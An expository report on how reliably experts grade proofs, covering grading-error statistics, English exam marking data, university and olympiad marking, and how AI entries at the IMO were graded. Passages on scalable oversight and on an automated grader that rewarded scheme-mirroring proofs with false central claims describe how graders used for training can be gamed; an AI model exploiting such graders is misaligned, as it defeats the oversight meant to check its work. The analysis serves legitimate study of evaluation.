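# How Reliably Experts Can Grade Reasoning at or Beyond Their Own Level

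## What it means to grade a proof, and how grading error is measured

Grading a proof means deciding whether it establishes its conclusion, or what mark to give it. Examiners grade students' proofs, and referees grade proofs in papers submitted to journals. People now also have to grade proofs written by AI systems, including proofs of results that were open until 2026. It therefore matters how often experts are right when they judge an AI system's proof to be correct.

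How reliably experts grade proofs matters because researchers turn their verdicts into benchmark scores, as *IMProofBench* (2025) does for research-level problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls human evaluation the gold standard for proofs and bases all its main results on it. Expert verdicts can also influence training. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected expert marks from 0 to 7 on 435 AI-written solutions and searched for the automated grader that came closest to those marks. They proposed using that grader to provide reward signals, the scores from which a model learns.

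Researchers also test automated graders by comparing their grades with those of people. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, two experts marked each proof where possible and a third resolved disagreements. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts marked 48 solutions separately, then discussed their differences and settled on one grade for each. Both papers use the human grade as the answer key, so an automated grader loses points for catching an error that both experts missed.

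In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give proving a mathematical result as an example of a "crisp" research task, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. They contrast these with "fuzzy" tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. But they also list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make, and if such a proof convinces experts, they will agree and be wrong. Greiffenhagen, who drew on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals, calls it "surprisingly difficult" to check whether an argument is a proof.

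### Proofs, gaps and judges

A proof is an argument that reaches its conclusion from accepted premises by steps that each follow from what came before. In *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, Line Edslev Andersen (2021) adds that different experts can check a proof step by step, and that mathematicians accept it only once a number of experts have done so.

Written proofs seldom spell out every step. A gap is a step that the writer asserts without sufficient argument, whether or not the step is true. Mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose, as Andersen's *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020) observes, and a competent reader can usually fill them.

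A judge here is anyone who decides whether a piece of reasoning is correct or what mark it earns. The judge must decide whether a doubtful step is true and whether the writer needed to justify it. How much justification is needed depends on the setting. Ma and colleagues include a marking scheme, a list of what earns or loses marks, for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The reference solution begins by reducing the problem to a simpler case. The reduction is sound, but a contestant who makes it without justification can get at most 6 of the 7 marks. Readers of a research paper might not object to the same omission.

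### Definitive marks, bias and noise

Examination boards have been measuring grading error for much longer than AI researchers have, and their approach carries over. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, a technical report for England's examinations regulator Ofqual, describe how the boards monitor examiners. Senior examiners mark a selection of answers in advance, and the mark they set is the definitive mark. The board slips these answers into an ordinary examiner's pile, typically at a rate of about one in twenty, and the examiner marks them without knowing which they are. The examiner's mark minus the definitive mark is the error. Over many answers the errors have an average and a scatter, which gives the model:

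observed mark = definitive mark + bias + noise

Bias is the average error, positive for a lenient judge and negative for a severe one. Noise is the scatter that remains, usually measured by the standard deviation. It includes differences between judges and changes in one judge's grades from one occasion to the next.

*Quantifying marker agreement* (Bramley, 2007) gives the example of a hypothetical examiner who marks 90 answers worth three marks each. The examiner gives the correct mark on 70 answers, too low a mark on 14 and too high a mark on 6. The average error is −0.12 marks, so the examiner is slightly severe, and the standard deviation of the errors is 0.63. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. For Bramley's examiner, bias (the average error) contributes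 0.01 and noise (the standard deviation) contributes 0.40, so almost all of the mean squared error of 0.41 is noise.

A benchmark score averages many verdicts, so independent noise in the grading largely cancels out, but bias remains in full. For someone who wants to know whether one particular proof is right, both bias and noise can make the verdict wrong.

The model's weak point is the definitive mark. Rhead and colleagues concede that it may be wrong, and they treat it as a warning sign when examiners most often award a different mark. There may also be no single right mark. Ofqual (2019) gives the example of an essay on the boundary between two levels of the marking scheme, for which 7 and 8 are equally legitimate. This is less of a problem for proofs, since a step either follows or does not, but deciding whether a proof with a gap deserves 5 or 6 out of 7 takes much the same judgement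 as marking an essay.

### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Often there is no definitive mark, so researchers compare judges with each other. Exact agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict or mark. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even if neither judge reads the proofs, because two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time.

Suppose two judges read the same 200 proofs, each accepts 90% of them, and they agree on 85%. These figures determine how many proofs both judges accept, how many both reject, and how many each accepts alone.

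| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Judge A rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

If both judges had instead handed out their acceptances at random, they would both have accepted 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the proofs and both rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds that level. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, write it as

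κ = (Pa − Pc) / (1 − Pc)

where Pa is the observed agreement and Pc the chance agreement. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The bottom rows of the table explain the low figure: of the 20 proofs that judge A rejects, judge B rejects only 5. Had each judge accepted half of the proofs, with the same 85% agreement, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70.

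A kappa of 0.17 may not describe these judges fairly. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes a paradox in which kappa can be low even when agreement is strong, and shows that the effect becomes evident once one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Westover and colleagues attribute the problem to Cohen's method of calculating chance agreement, which in effect assumes that judges always guess. Kappa doesn't account for the possibility that two judges pass most proofs because they correctly see that most are sound.

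Westover and colleagues prefer a model in which judges always classify easy cases correctly and toss a coin on hard ones. Chance agreement then equals the observed rate of disagreement, and the two judges in the table score (0.85 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.82. That looks too high, because judges who tossed coins often enough to disagree on 30 proofs should also have rejected about 15 together by chance, and these two rejected only 5 together. The assumption that judges are always right about easy cases also fits proofs poorly, because it leaves out flaws that nobody notices.

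Bramley's simpler objection to kappa is that an examination board wants to know how far its markers fall short of perfection, not how far they beat chance. Kappa is still a useful check on high agreement figures, provided the reader also sees the exact agreement and the share of proofs each judge accepts.

### False acceptance, and why agreement is not accuracy

Two numbers describe how accurately a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of flawed proofs that the judge passes. S is the share of correct proofs that the judge passes, or 1 minus the false rejection rate. A perfect judge has F = 0 and S = 1. Neither number means much alone, because a judge who passes every proof also has S = 1, but with F = 1.

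We can answer the question about the expert and the AI proof exactly if we know F, S and p, where p is the share of correct proofs among those that reach the judge.

share of accepted proofs that are correct = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct proofs (S = 0.95) and 20% of incorrect ones (F = 0.20). If 80% of incoming proofs are correct, then 95% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 20% of incoming proofs are correct, that figure drops to 54%, even though S and F are unchanged. A judge's good record with one source of proofs therefore may not hold for another. F matters even more when an AI system can make many attempts at the same problem.

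F cannot be inferred from exact agreement or kappa. Suppose 40 of 200 proofs are flawed. Both judges miss the errors in 30 of the flawed proofs, catch the errors in the other ten, and accept every correct proof. Exact agreement is then 100% and kappa is 1, but F is 75%. This is plausible because judges with the same training may well skim the same routine-looking lines.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare assessing judgments without known correct answers to looking at a shooting target from behind, where you can see how scattered the holes are but not how far they lie from the bull's-eye. Researchers can therefore measure noise without knowing the correct answers, but they can't detect an error that all the judges share. Bramley uses "accuracy" only for comparisons with a known correct mark, and "agreement" for other comparisons. Ofqual's *Review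 of Quality of Marking Interim Report* (2013) asks for both, in that marks should be close to the candidate's true score no matter who marks the work.

Disagreement between two judges sets a minimum for their average error rate. When they give opposite verdicts on a proof that is either acceptable or not, one of them is wrong. Two judges who split on 15% of proofs must therefore have an average error rate of at least 7.5%. Agreement does not set a maximum error rate, and neither does a consensus reached by discussion. Discussion may correct a slip that one judge noticed, but it will probably not correct an error that both missed.

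### What the judge could have worked out alone

The likely size of F depends on the judge's care, general ability and relation to the problem. Sometimes the judge knows the answer. The experts who marked for Ma and colleagues had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, so much of their work was comparison. These materials help less when a solution takes an unexpected route. The graders for *QEDBENCH* had instructions to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it departed from the reference solution. To do that, a grader has to follow the new argument itself.

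In other cases the judge doesn't have an answer but could have found one, given time. This is often true of a referee reading a paper in a familiar specialty. The judge can test a doubtful step by trying to prove it, and may sense that the proof gets past a hard part of the problem too easily. *QEDBENCH* tried to ensure this competence by giving evaluators only problems from the fields in which they publish.

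A judge may still be able to check a proof they could not have found, because following an argument is usually easier than inventing it. But the judge has no independent sense of where the difficulty lies and must rely on what the writer chose to include. If the proof skips a step, the judge may be unable to tell whether the omission is routine or fatal. The boundary between this case and the previous one is also blurred, since a judge might have been able to find most of a long proof but not its central idea.

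Grading proofs beyond the judge's own level is a problem in scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. An earlier definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) attributes to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerns making effective use of limited human oversight. Proof grading faces both problems. Even on university-level mathematics, the 48 evaluators for *QEDBENCH* spent more than 1,000 hours in total.

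Bowman and colleagues also describe sandwiching, an experimental design for studying such supervision while experts can still check the outcome. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-expert participants then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only evaluate the result at the end. The experts play the same role as the senior examiners who set definitive marks, and their evaluation lets researchers see how often the participants were wrong. When a proof is beyond every available expert, nobody can fill that role just by reading it, so F is hardest to measure on the proofs that the judge has the least basis for grading.

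## Examination marking, where the examiner knows the answer

School examinations give human graders about the best conditions they are likely to get. Thousands of candidates answer the same question, the examiner has a marking scheme for it, and senior colleagues have already agreed marks for a sample of the answers. The work is also well within the examiner's ability. In a letter to a member of Parliament, Ofqual (2025) said the average examiner had ten years of examining experience and twenty of teaching. If examiners still disagree under these conditions, judges of harder reasoning will probably do worse.

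The best data come from England, where pupils take GCSEs at about 16 and AS and A levels at about 17 and 18. The exam boards mark around 15 million scripts in three months, according to Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019). They do most of this on screen, and the software usually gives examiners single questions to mark, so several examiners contribute to one candidate's total.

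### Seeds and double marking

Exam boards hide pre-marked answers, called seeds, among an examiner's ordinary work. Each seed is a real candidate's answer with a definitive mark, which is the mark the candidate will receive. When an examiner marks a seed, the software compares their mark with the definitive one. If the difference is within the board's tolerance, the examiner carries on. Otherwise the board may give the examiner guidance or retraining, or stop them from marking.

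Some boards also use blind double marking, typically for long answers. They choose answers at random, and two examiners mark each one independently. In the version that Rhead and colleagues call consensual, the candidate gets the higher of the two marks if they are close enough. This is slightly lenient, because the higher of two noisy marks will on average be too high. In the hierarchical version, the second examiner is always senior, and their mark stands.

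Rhead and colleagues (2018) analysed these records from the summer 2017 exams. Their analysis covered 453 components (a component is usually a single exam paper) and about 16.4 million marking events, each of which pairs an examiner's mark with a second mark, usually the definitive one. About 16.2 million of the events came from seeds and 198,000 from double marking. For 86 full qualifications, the data were complete enough to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the definitive grade, which is the grade that definitive marks on every question would produce. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 0.95 for every qualification.

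Essays account for most of the difference between subjects. Mathematics questions in these exams generally carry few marks and have an objectively correct answer. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, describes how examiners can mark such questions by matching the answer line against the marking scheme. To mark an essay, or an answer that the scheme did not anticipate, they have to evaluate it, which means working out what the candidate is claiming and whether the logic holds. Grading a proof is almost entirely evaluation, so the 0.96 for mathematics is a poor guide to how well people grade proofs.

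Ofqual also ran a more direct test, reported in *Marking consistency studies*. For each of 23 exam papers, Holmes, Morin and colleagues recruited up to eight examiners and had them all mark the same 100 scripts. The examiners' marks scattered a little more widely around the principal examiner's than the seed data had suggested, but largely the same papers had the most scatter under both methods. Principal examiners then rated their colleagues' marking, and the researchers left out anyone whose work they judged problematic. This excluded 14 of the 59 examiners recruited for English literature and none of the 24 for mathematics.

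There appear to be no later figures of the same kind. Sherwood's *Exam marking consistency*, written after the summer 2024 exams, says that Ofqual had published the reliability of final grades only once, in November 2018. Ofqual's 2025 letter relies on existing research and gives no new figures. Ofqual does publish the outcome of challenges every year. Its *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports that schools challenged 58,830 AS and A level grades in summer 2025, and that the boards changed 24.1% of them, nearly all upwards. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found a marking error in 38.8% of the 513,045 components they looked at that summer. Neither rate applies to exams in general, because schools presumably challenge marks that look too low or fall just short of a boundary.

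### How errors on questions become errors in grades

Rhead and colleagues did not have whole sets of scripts that two examiners had graded. They built their probabilities up from single questions. Every question has an average error and a variance, V, which is the square of the standard deviation of the errors. For a paper with n questions, they add the variances:

V(total) = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ

The variances of the marking errors on each question can simply be added only if the errors on different questions are unrelated. They are assumed to be unrelated because different examiners usually mark different questions. The square root of the total variance is σ, the standard deviation of the error on the whole paper. The average errors on the questions also add up, to a total bias b.

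The next step treats the error on the total as normally distributed and asks how likely it is to carry the candidate over a grade boundary. If a grade runs from a lowest mark L to a highest mark U, and the candidate's definitive total is m, then

P(definitive grade) = Φ((U + ½ − m − b) / σ) − Φ((L − ½ − m − b) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The half marks allow for totals being whole numbers.

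Suppose the grade runs from 60 to 69, σ is 3 and there is no bias.

| Definitive mark | Chance of a lower grade | Chance of a higher grade | Chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.43 | less than 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 62 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 65 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 69 | less than 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The examiners are equally good in every row, and only the distance to the boundaries differs. If candidates are spread evenly over the ten marks, their average chance of the definitive grade is 0.76. Rhead and colleagues take the same kind of average over the whole mark range, weighting each mark by the number of candidates who received it. Bias reduces the chance further. If examiners were two marks too lenient on average, the candidate who deserves 65 could expect 67, and the chance of the definitive grade would drop from 0.90 to 0.79.

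The width of the grade matters as much as σ. If an exam doesn't spread candidates out, its grades are narrow, and more candidates get the wrong grade even if the marking is no worse. So the gap between 0.96 and 0.52 reflects the design of the exams as well as the consistency of the examiners.

If a qualification consists of three papers like the one in the table, each grade becomes 30 marks wide. But σ rises only to 3 × √3, or about 5.2, because errors on different papers often partly cancel out. The average chance of receiving the definitive grade therefore rises from 0.76 to 0.86. In the real data, the probability is also higher for whole qualifications than for their component papers.

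Errors also cancel within a paper. If a paper has 20 questions worth five marks each, and the error on each question has a standard deviation of 0.67 marks (13% of the marks available), the standard deviation for the whole paper is 0.67 × √20, or 3 marks out of 100. This is one reason why shortening an exam can make its grades less reliable. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that exam length and grade reliability are linked, though he thought GCSE exams could be cut by a few hours per pupil without harm (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026).

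A verdict on one proof is like the mark on an exam paper with a single question, so there are no other marks to offset an error. With more judges, some errors can cancel out, as long as the judges don't all make the same mistake.

Examiners' biases may not cancel out. One component that Rhead and colleagues studied had two optional questions. Examiners marked one of them 2.5 marks too severely on average and the other 1.2 marks too leniently, so two equally good candidates could have ended up 3.7 marks apart because they chose different questions.

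### How far to trust the seeds

All of these estimates depend on the seeds. The definitive mark may be wrong, and boards keep no formal record of which senior examiners set it or how they arrived at it. Some examiners may also meet a seed that they helped to mark or have already had feedback on, and remember the answer. That would make agreement look better than it is.

Rhead and colleagues admit that a board could easily improve its figures by seeding only answers that are straightforward to mark. They assume that the boards' seeds are a fair sample, neither too easy nor too hard, and that questions marked by computer, such as multiple choice, are free of marking error. The choice of test items also affects tests of proof graders. If the flawed proofs have conspicuous errors, the graders' false acceptance rate will look lower than it would on proofs with subtle errors.

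For essays, where several marks may be legitimate, the published probabilities of receiving a legitimate grade also err in the other direction. They would be higher if the boards recorded every defensible mark, but nobody knows by how much.

### Whether one grade in four is wrong

These numbers became controversial when the consultant Dennis Sherwood published *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* He averaged the probabilities for the 14 subjects with complete data, weighting them by the number of candidates. The average was about 75%, so he concluded that the other 25% of grades were wrong. For a single summer, that meant about 200,000 A level grades and more than 1.3 million GCSE grades. The 14 subjects covered over 60% of all grades, and he calculated that even if every other subject were as reliable as mathematics, about 18% of all grades would still be wrong.

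Sherwood used "wrong" to mean that another examiner would have given the work a different grade, not that the examiner had been careless. In his example, a script might legitimately earn 53, 54 or 55 marks while the boundary for the next grade lies at 55, so the candidate's grade depends on who marks the script.

The Sunday Times ran an article on the research in August 2019, just before that year's A level results. Ofqual's *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) complained that the article "fundamentally misrepresents" the research. Ofqual argued that the study was about what follows when an answer has no single right mark, and that more than one grade could legitimately reflect the same performance. Curnock Cook, a former director at the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, made the same case in *How reliable are exam grades?* She added that nearly all grades fall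 within one grade of the definitive one, which she described as the internationally accepted benchmark, and that only about 1% of AS and A level grades had changed after review the previous year.

The 1% is weak evidence, because a grade can change only if someone challenges it, and about a quarter of challenges to A level grades succeed. Sherwood, for his part, described the study as blind double marking of a very large number of exams, but nearly all the data came from seeds and the grade probabilities came from a model. Tom Harvey, an examiner, pointed this out in the comments below Sherwood's article and added that seeds often provoke disagreement, which is part of their purpose. The two sides accept roughly the same figure, 75%, and differ mainly over what to call the remaining 25%. Ofqual is right that a grade can differ from the definitive one without being wrong, though Sherwood is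 right that this is little comfort to a candidate who misses a university place because of the difference.

Ofqual's defence is much weaker for pass-or-fail verdicts on proofs, because opposite verdicts by the same standard can't both be right. Being within one grade of the correct one is also no reassurance when the only grades are pass and fail, because any verdict would meet that test.

### Marking proofs at university

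Researchers have published much less about how consistently people mark students' proofs. In one small study, by Moore, four mathematics professors graded six proofs, and their scores varied considerably. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* that a major source of the variation was disagreement over how serious a mistake was, which mattered more than plain errors in assessing the proofs. Professors could therefore notice the same flaw and still give different scores. Six proofs are too few to show how common this kind of disagreement is.

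Gohr and colleagues needed human marks to test an AI teaching assistant against at Imperial College London. Three experienced students wrote 65 answers to first-year problems, such as deriving familiar properties of numbers from axioms. Some answers contained deliberate errors of the kind a struggling student might make. One person marked all 65 answers from 0 to 5, and two others marked half each, so each answer received two independent marks.

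The two marks were the same for 32.3% of the answers and within one mark of each other for 72.3%. Their correlation was 0.49. If all marks were whole numbers, the published averages determine the rest of the distribution.

| Difference between the two marks | Answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| 1 mark | 26 |
| 2 marks | 10 |
| 3 marks | 8 |

A difference of three marks is large on this scale. In the final criteria, a 5 means a correct and complete solution, and a 2 means an approach that would need substantial improvement. The problems were easy by university standards, and the markers should have had no trouble solving them. Gohr and colleagues partly blame the lack of detailed marking schemes. Their criteria described each mark in general terms, such as "minor mistakes" for a 4 and "significant errors or gaps" for a 3, so the markers had to decide which description fitted.

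The comparison with school exams is less unfavourable when marks are added up over many proofs. If the two sets of marks were equally noisy and equally severe, each had a standard deviation of about one mark, or a fifth of the scale for a single proof. Over an exam of 20 such proofs, independent errors would give a standard deviation of about 4.6 marks out of 100. That is not far from what Rhead and colleagues found for single physics papers, where the standard deviation was typically within 4% of the maximum mark. A course with many such proofs could therefore produce reasonably reliable final grades even though the mark on any one proof was unreliable.

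Agreement was much higher in a study at Princeton. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) took the hardest proof question from an assignment in an undergraduate computer science course and sampled 30 students' submissions. The question had five parts that built on one another. For each part, one graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant independently chose the best-fitting description of the solution's quality from a course-specific list. They chose the same description in 130 of 150 cases (86.7%).

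Agreement varied a good deal between parts. It was 97% on the first, 100% on the second, 73% on the third, 70% on the fourth and 93% on the last. The high figures may simply mean that nearly all the students did equally well on those parts. On the fourth part, the assistants disagreed about nine of the 30 answers. If only one description was right for each answer, their average error rate on that part was at least 15%.

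Mahinpei and colleagues also found that the assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. This differs from Moore's finding, perhaps because a list of fixed descriptions leaves graders less freedom to decide how heavily to penalise a flaw. When OpenAI's o3-mini model disagreed with the assistants, it had often identified the mistake correctly but penalised it more heavily than they did.

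Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. A more detailed marking scheme, such as those used in mathematical olympiads, can settle how many marks to deduct for a known flaw. It helps much less with a flaw the grader doesn't see, unless the scheme lists it. Williamson notes a similar weakness in people who check AI systems' output. They may do worse at checking than at the original task, particularly when most of the material is correct.

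Judges accept flawed proofs when they miss errors, and comparing two graders reveals only some of the misses. Suppose each of two graders independently misses the flaw in one out of five flawed answers. They will disagree about 32% of the flawed answers, which someone can then recheck. They will both pass another 4%, which will count as agreement. That share will be larger if some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

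## Olympiad grading and the effect of marking schemes

In mathematical olympiads, secondary-school students write complete proofs. Graders mark the proofs with a detailed marking scheme, and usually at least two people read each script, so olympiads are a good place to see how much a scheme can reduce disagreement between graders. AI developers also use olympiad problems to compare their models, and several studies of proof grading have adopted the olympiad scale of 0 to 7.

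The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each country sends up to six contestants, who get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days. Each solution earns a whole number of marks from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42.

### How the IMO settles a mark

The International Mathematical Olympiad calls its grading process coordination. According to its *Regulations* (2025), the host country supplies the coordinators, who work in a separate team for each problem. A problem captain leads each team, and a chief coordinator directs the whole process. The leaders of the national teams form the jury, which chooses the problems and approves the marking schemes before the contest.

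Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (writing as vEnhance, 2025) that coordinators begin by trying to solve the problem themselves. They then discuss the possible solutions and decide how many points each kind of progress should earn. They have to do this before seeing any scripts, which Chen considers one of the hardest parts of writing a marking scheme.

After the contest, the coordinators read the scripts, and each team's leader and deputy leader separately read their own contestants' scripts using the same marking scheme. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy leader to agree on a mark for each contestant. The leaders argue for the best mark they can honestly defend, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.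 In 2024 no dispute reached the jury, and Imre Leader, who had briefed the coordinators, said that they never even had to consider sending one there.

Leaders gain marks for their team by finding merit that the coordinators overlooked, which should make false rejection less likely. But they gain nothing by pointing out an overlooked error, so the main protection against false acceptance is the coordinators' own reading, and an error the coordinators miss will probably go uncorrected at the meeting. The final marks are also a poor measure of noise, since they don't show how far apart leaders and coordinators were at the start.

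### Planning for solutions nobody has seen

Chen's problem in 2024 was about a snail crossing a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. One monster hides in every row except the first and last, and no two monsters share a column. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the first row but remembers where the monster was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

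The coordinators classified every strategy that achieves this minimum. Any correct strategy had to fit their description, so they could plan for almost everything in advance. Their scheme had eleven items, but for nearly all scripts only two mattered. One gave a mark for the idea behind the easier case of the official solution, and the other for the idea behind the harder case. Most scripts earned 0, 1 or 7.

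Even so, the first draft took most of a day. The coordinators found it hard to define the two items clearly while still covering every solution, and they settled for long-winded wording. Chen spent most of several meetings explaining the items to leaders, using diagrams from an appendix.

In 2025 Chen worked on a problem about functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n. Many correct solutions were similar and passed through clear milestones, but this time the coordinators had no complete classification.

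The coordinators argued at length about a mark deduction that, as far as Chen knows, no script ever called for. They did not plan for three situations that arose: proving a key fact only under an extra assumption, giving too low a value for c because of a small slip in counting powers of 2, and constructing an example that was right except for the value f(2) = 8. These flaws are not especially hard to spot, but the coordinators had no agreed penalty for them.

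The 2025 scheme was also strict, and several times Chen had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it really was that strict. So a scheme can get people to agree on a mark even if some of them aren't convinced the contestant deserves it.

Both problems were probably easier to coordinate than most. Chen describes the 2025 problem as the cleanest of that year and says that most of the others "had a really rough time". The 2024 classification also depended on a proof about all optimal strategies. Coordinators will rarely have such a proof, and nobody could produce one for an open research problem before solving it.

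### How graders marked the AI entries

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said that the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow (Dawn, 2025). Three former IMO medallists independently graded each of OpenAI's proofs (Himalaya Times, 2025). Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the companies' statements, concluded that Google had taken part officially and OpenAI had not.

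Not all the grading at the event followed the usual process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate AI solutions on the spot. Coordinators normally consult the confidential marking scheme, hear from the leaders, and talk to each other and the problem captains to keep their marks consistent. The coordinator adds that there were no formal agreements or rules for the AI entries.

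These shortcuts matter less for complete solutions than for partial ones. A grader doesn't need a marking scheme to give a complete solution 7 marks, and five complete solutions earn 35. But a hurried grader can overlook a flaw, and even a small one would have changed the result. Chen notes that 45 contestants tied at 35, so a model with 34 would have ranked below all of them.

The procedure was more regular in 2026. *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to return their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company also known as RedNote, said that human intervention was strictly forbidden and that it submitted its model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (The Standard) reports that the model scored 42, which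 Xiaohongshu called the first perfect score by a large language model under the IMO's official judging process. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Huawei also announced a perfect score.

Most of this account comes from the companies, and the IMO's 2026 regulations contain no clause on AI entries, so it is unclear whether two coordinators read each AI script or whether anyone filled the leaders' role. Outside the official procedure, Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures gave the problems to four other models and reported 42 out of 42 for each. Those scores can't be compared with an official 42 without knowing who graded the proofs and how strictly.

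### How a scheme turns a proof into a mark

The IMO keeps its marking schemes confidential, but the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), which Evan Chen runs, publishes its schemes in full. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) explains how to write one. By tradition, an attempt that essentially solves the problem earns 5 to 7 marks, and one that doesn't earns 0 to 2. Marks of 3 and 4 are rare, so a contestant who finishes well ahead of another has usually solved more problems.

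To keep the two groups apart, many schemes don't add marks in the ordinary way. If a problem has two halves, each half might earn 2 marks alone while both together earn 7, which graders write as 2 + 2 = 7. The scheme for one USEMO problem from 2021 comes down to two rules:

mark for an incomplete solution = largest item earned

mark for a complete solution = 7 − largest deduction

A contestant who earns a 2-mark item and a 3-mark item but doesn't finish gets 3 marks, not 5.

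These rules also remove many small disagreements between graders' totals but make a few disagreements larger. If two graders disagree about a 1-mark item in an additive scheme, their totals differ by 1. If only the largest item counts and the contestant already has a 2-mark item, their totals are the same. But two graders who disagree about whether a gap is fatal might give 2 and 6 under the traditional scheme, and 5 and 6 under an additive one.

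Additive schemes can also be exploited. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, posted as vEnhance (2024), Chen calls a scheme exploitable if knowing it encourages contestants to do something other than solve problems, such as working through special cases and writing down easy observations with no intention of finishing. One 2018 IMO scheme gave a mark for proving that no number in a certain sequence could be zero, and Chen's first thought as a coach was that students now needed to know about such items. The usual defence of generous partial credit is that it encourages contestants who solve few problems.

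Developers who train AI models on marks could create the same incentive. Ma and colleagues suggested using their automated grader for training, but they found that it sometimes gave high marks to solutions whose sections and lemmas mirrored the marking scheme even though the central claim was false. Partial marks can still be useful in training. When they used automated graders to choose the best of 16 AI-written proofs, the proofs chosen by a grader that marked from 0 to 7 had an average expert mark of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a pass-or-fail grader. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62.

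### How well people with a scheme agree

ProofBench, the dataset of proofs that Ma and colleagues collected, covers 145 problems from six competitions, with three AI-written solutions to each. Five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates, marked the solutions. More than one expert marked 41% of them, and their marks were within one point of each other in 87.5% of cases. On the project's website, Ma and colleagues report over 90% agreement but don't define the term.

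Some features of the procedure could have raised these figures. Two experts first marked 108 solutions and discussed their differences to align their standards. The experts worked together in meeting rooms, and they could consult an AI-generated judgement of each solution before marking it. If two experts relied on the same judgement, their marks were not independent. Counting marks within one point of each other as agreement also groups 6 with 7, although only 7 means that the proof is fully correct.

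*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* also reports exact agreement. The researchers made its 48 test solutions from correct solutions to problems in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target mark for each one and planted errors that matched deductions in the marking scheme. The two experts' marks were equal for 58% of the solutions, within one point for 85% and within two for 94%.

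| Difference between the two marks | Solutions |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| 1 mark | 13 |
| 2 marks | 4 |
| 3 marks or more | 3 |

The experts gave different marks to 20 of the 48 solutions, although this should have been an easy test for a marking scheme. The solutions were altered versions of reference solutions, so the experts did not have to judge unfamiliar methods, and the planted errors corresponded to deductions in the scheme. In some cases one expert may have missed an error, and in others they may have seen the same error but disagreed about how much of the later argument it spoiled. The researchers note that a gap in a fundamental step typically leads to deductions on several other items too.

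Gohr and colleagues' markers, who had only general descriptions of each mark, agreed exactly on just 32.3% of answers, even though their scale of 0 to 5 left less room to disagree. This suggests that a problem-specific scheme helps, but the evidence is weak because the graders and problems also differed. A proper test would have similar graders mark the same proofs with and without a scheme, and none of these studies did that with human graders.

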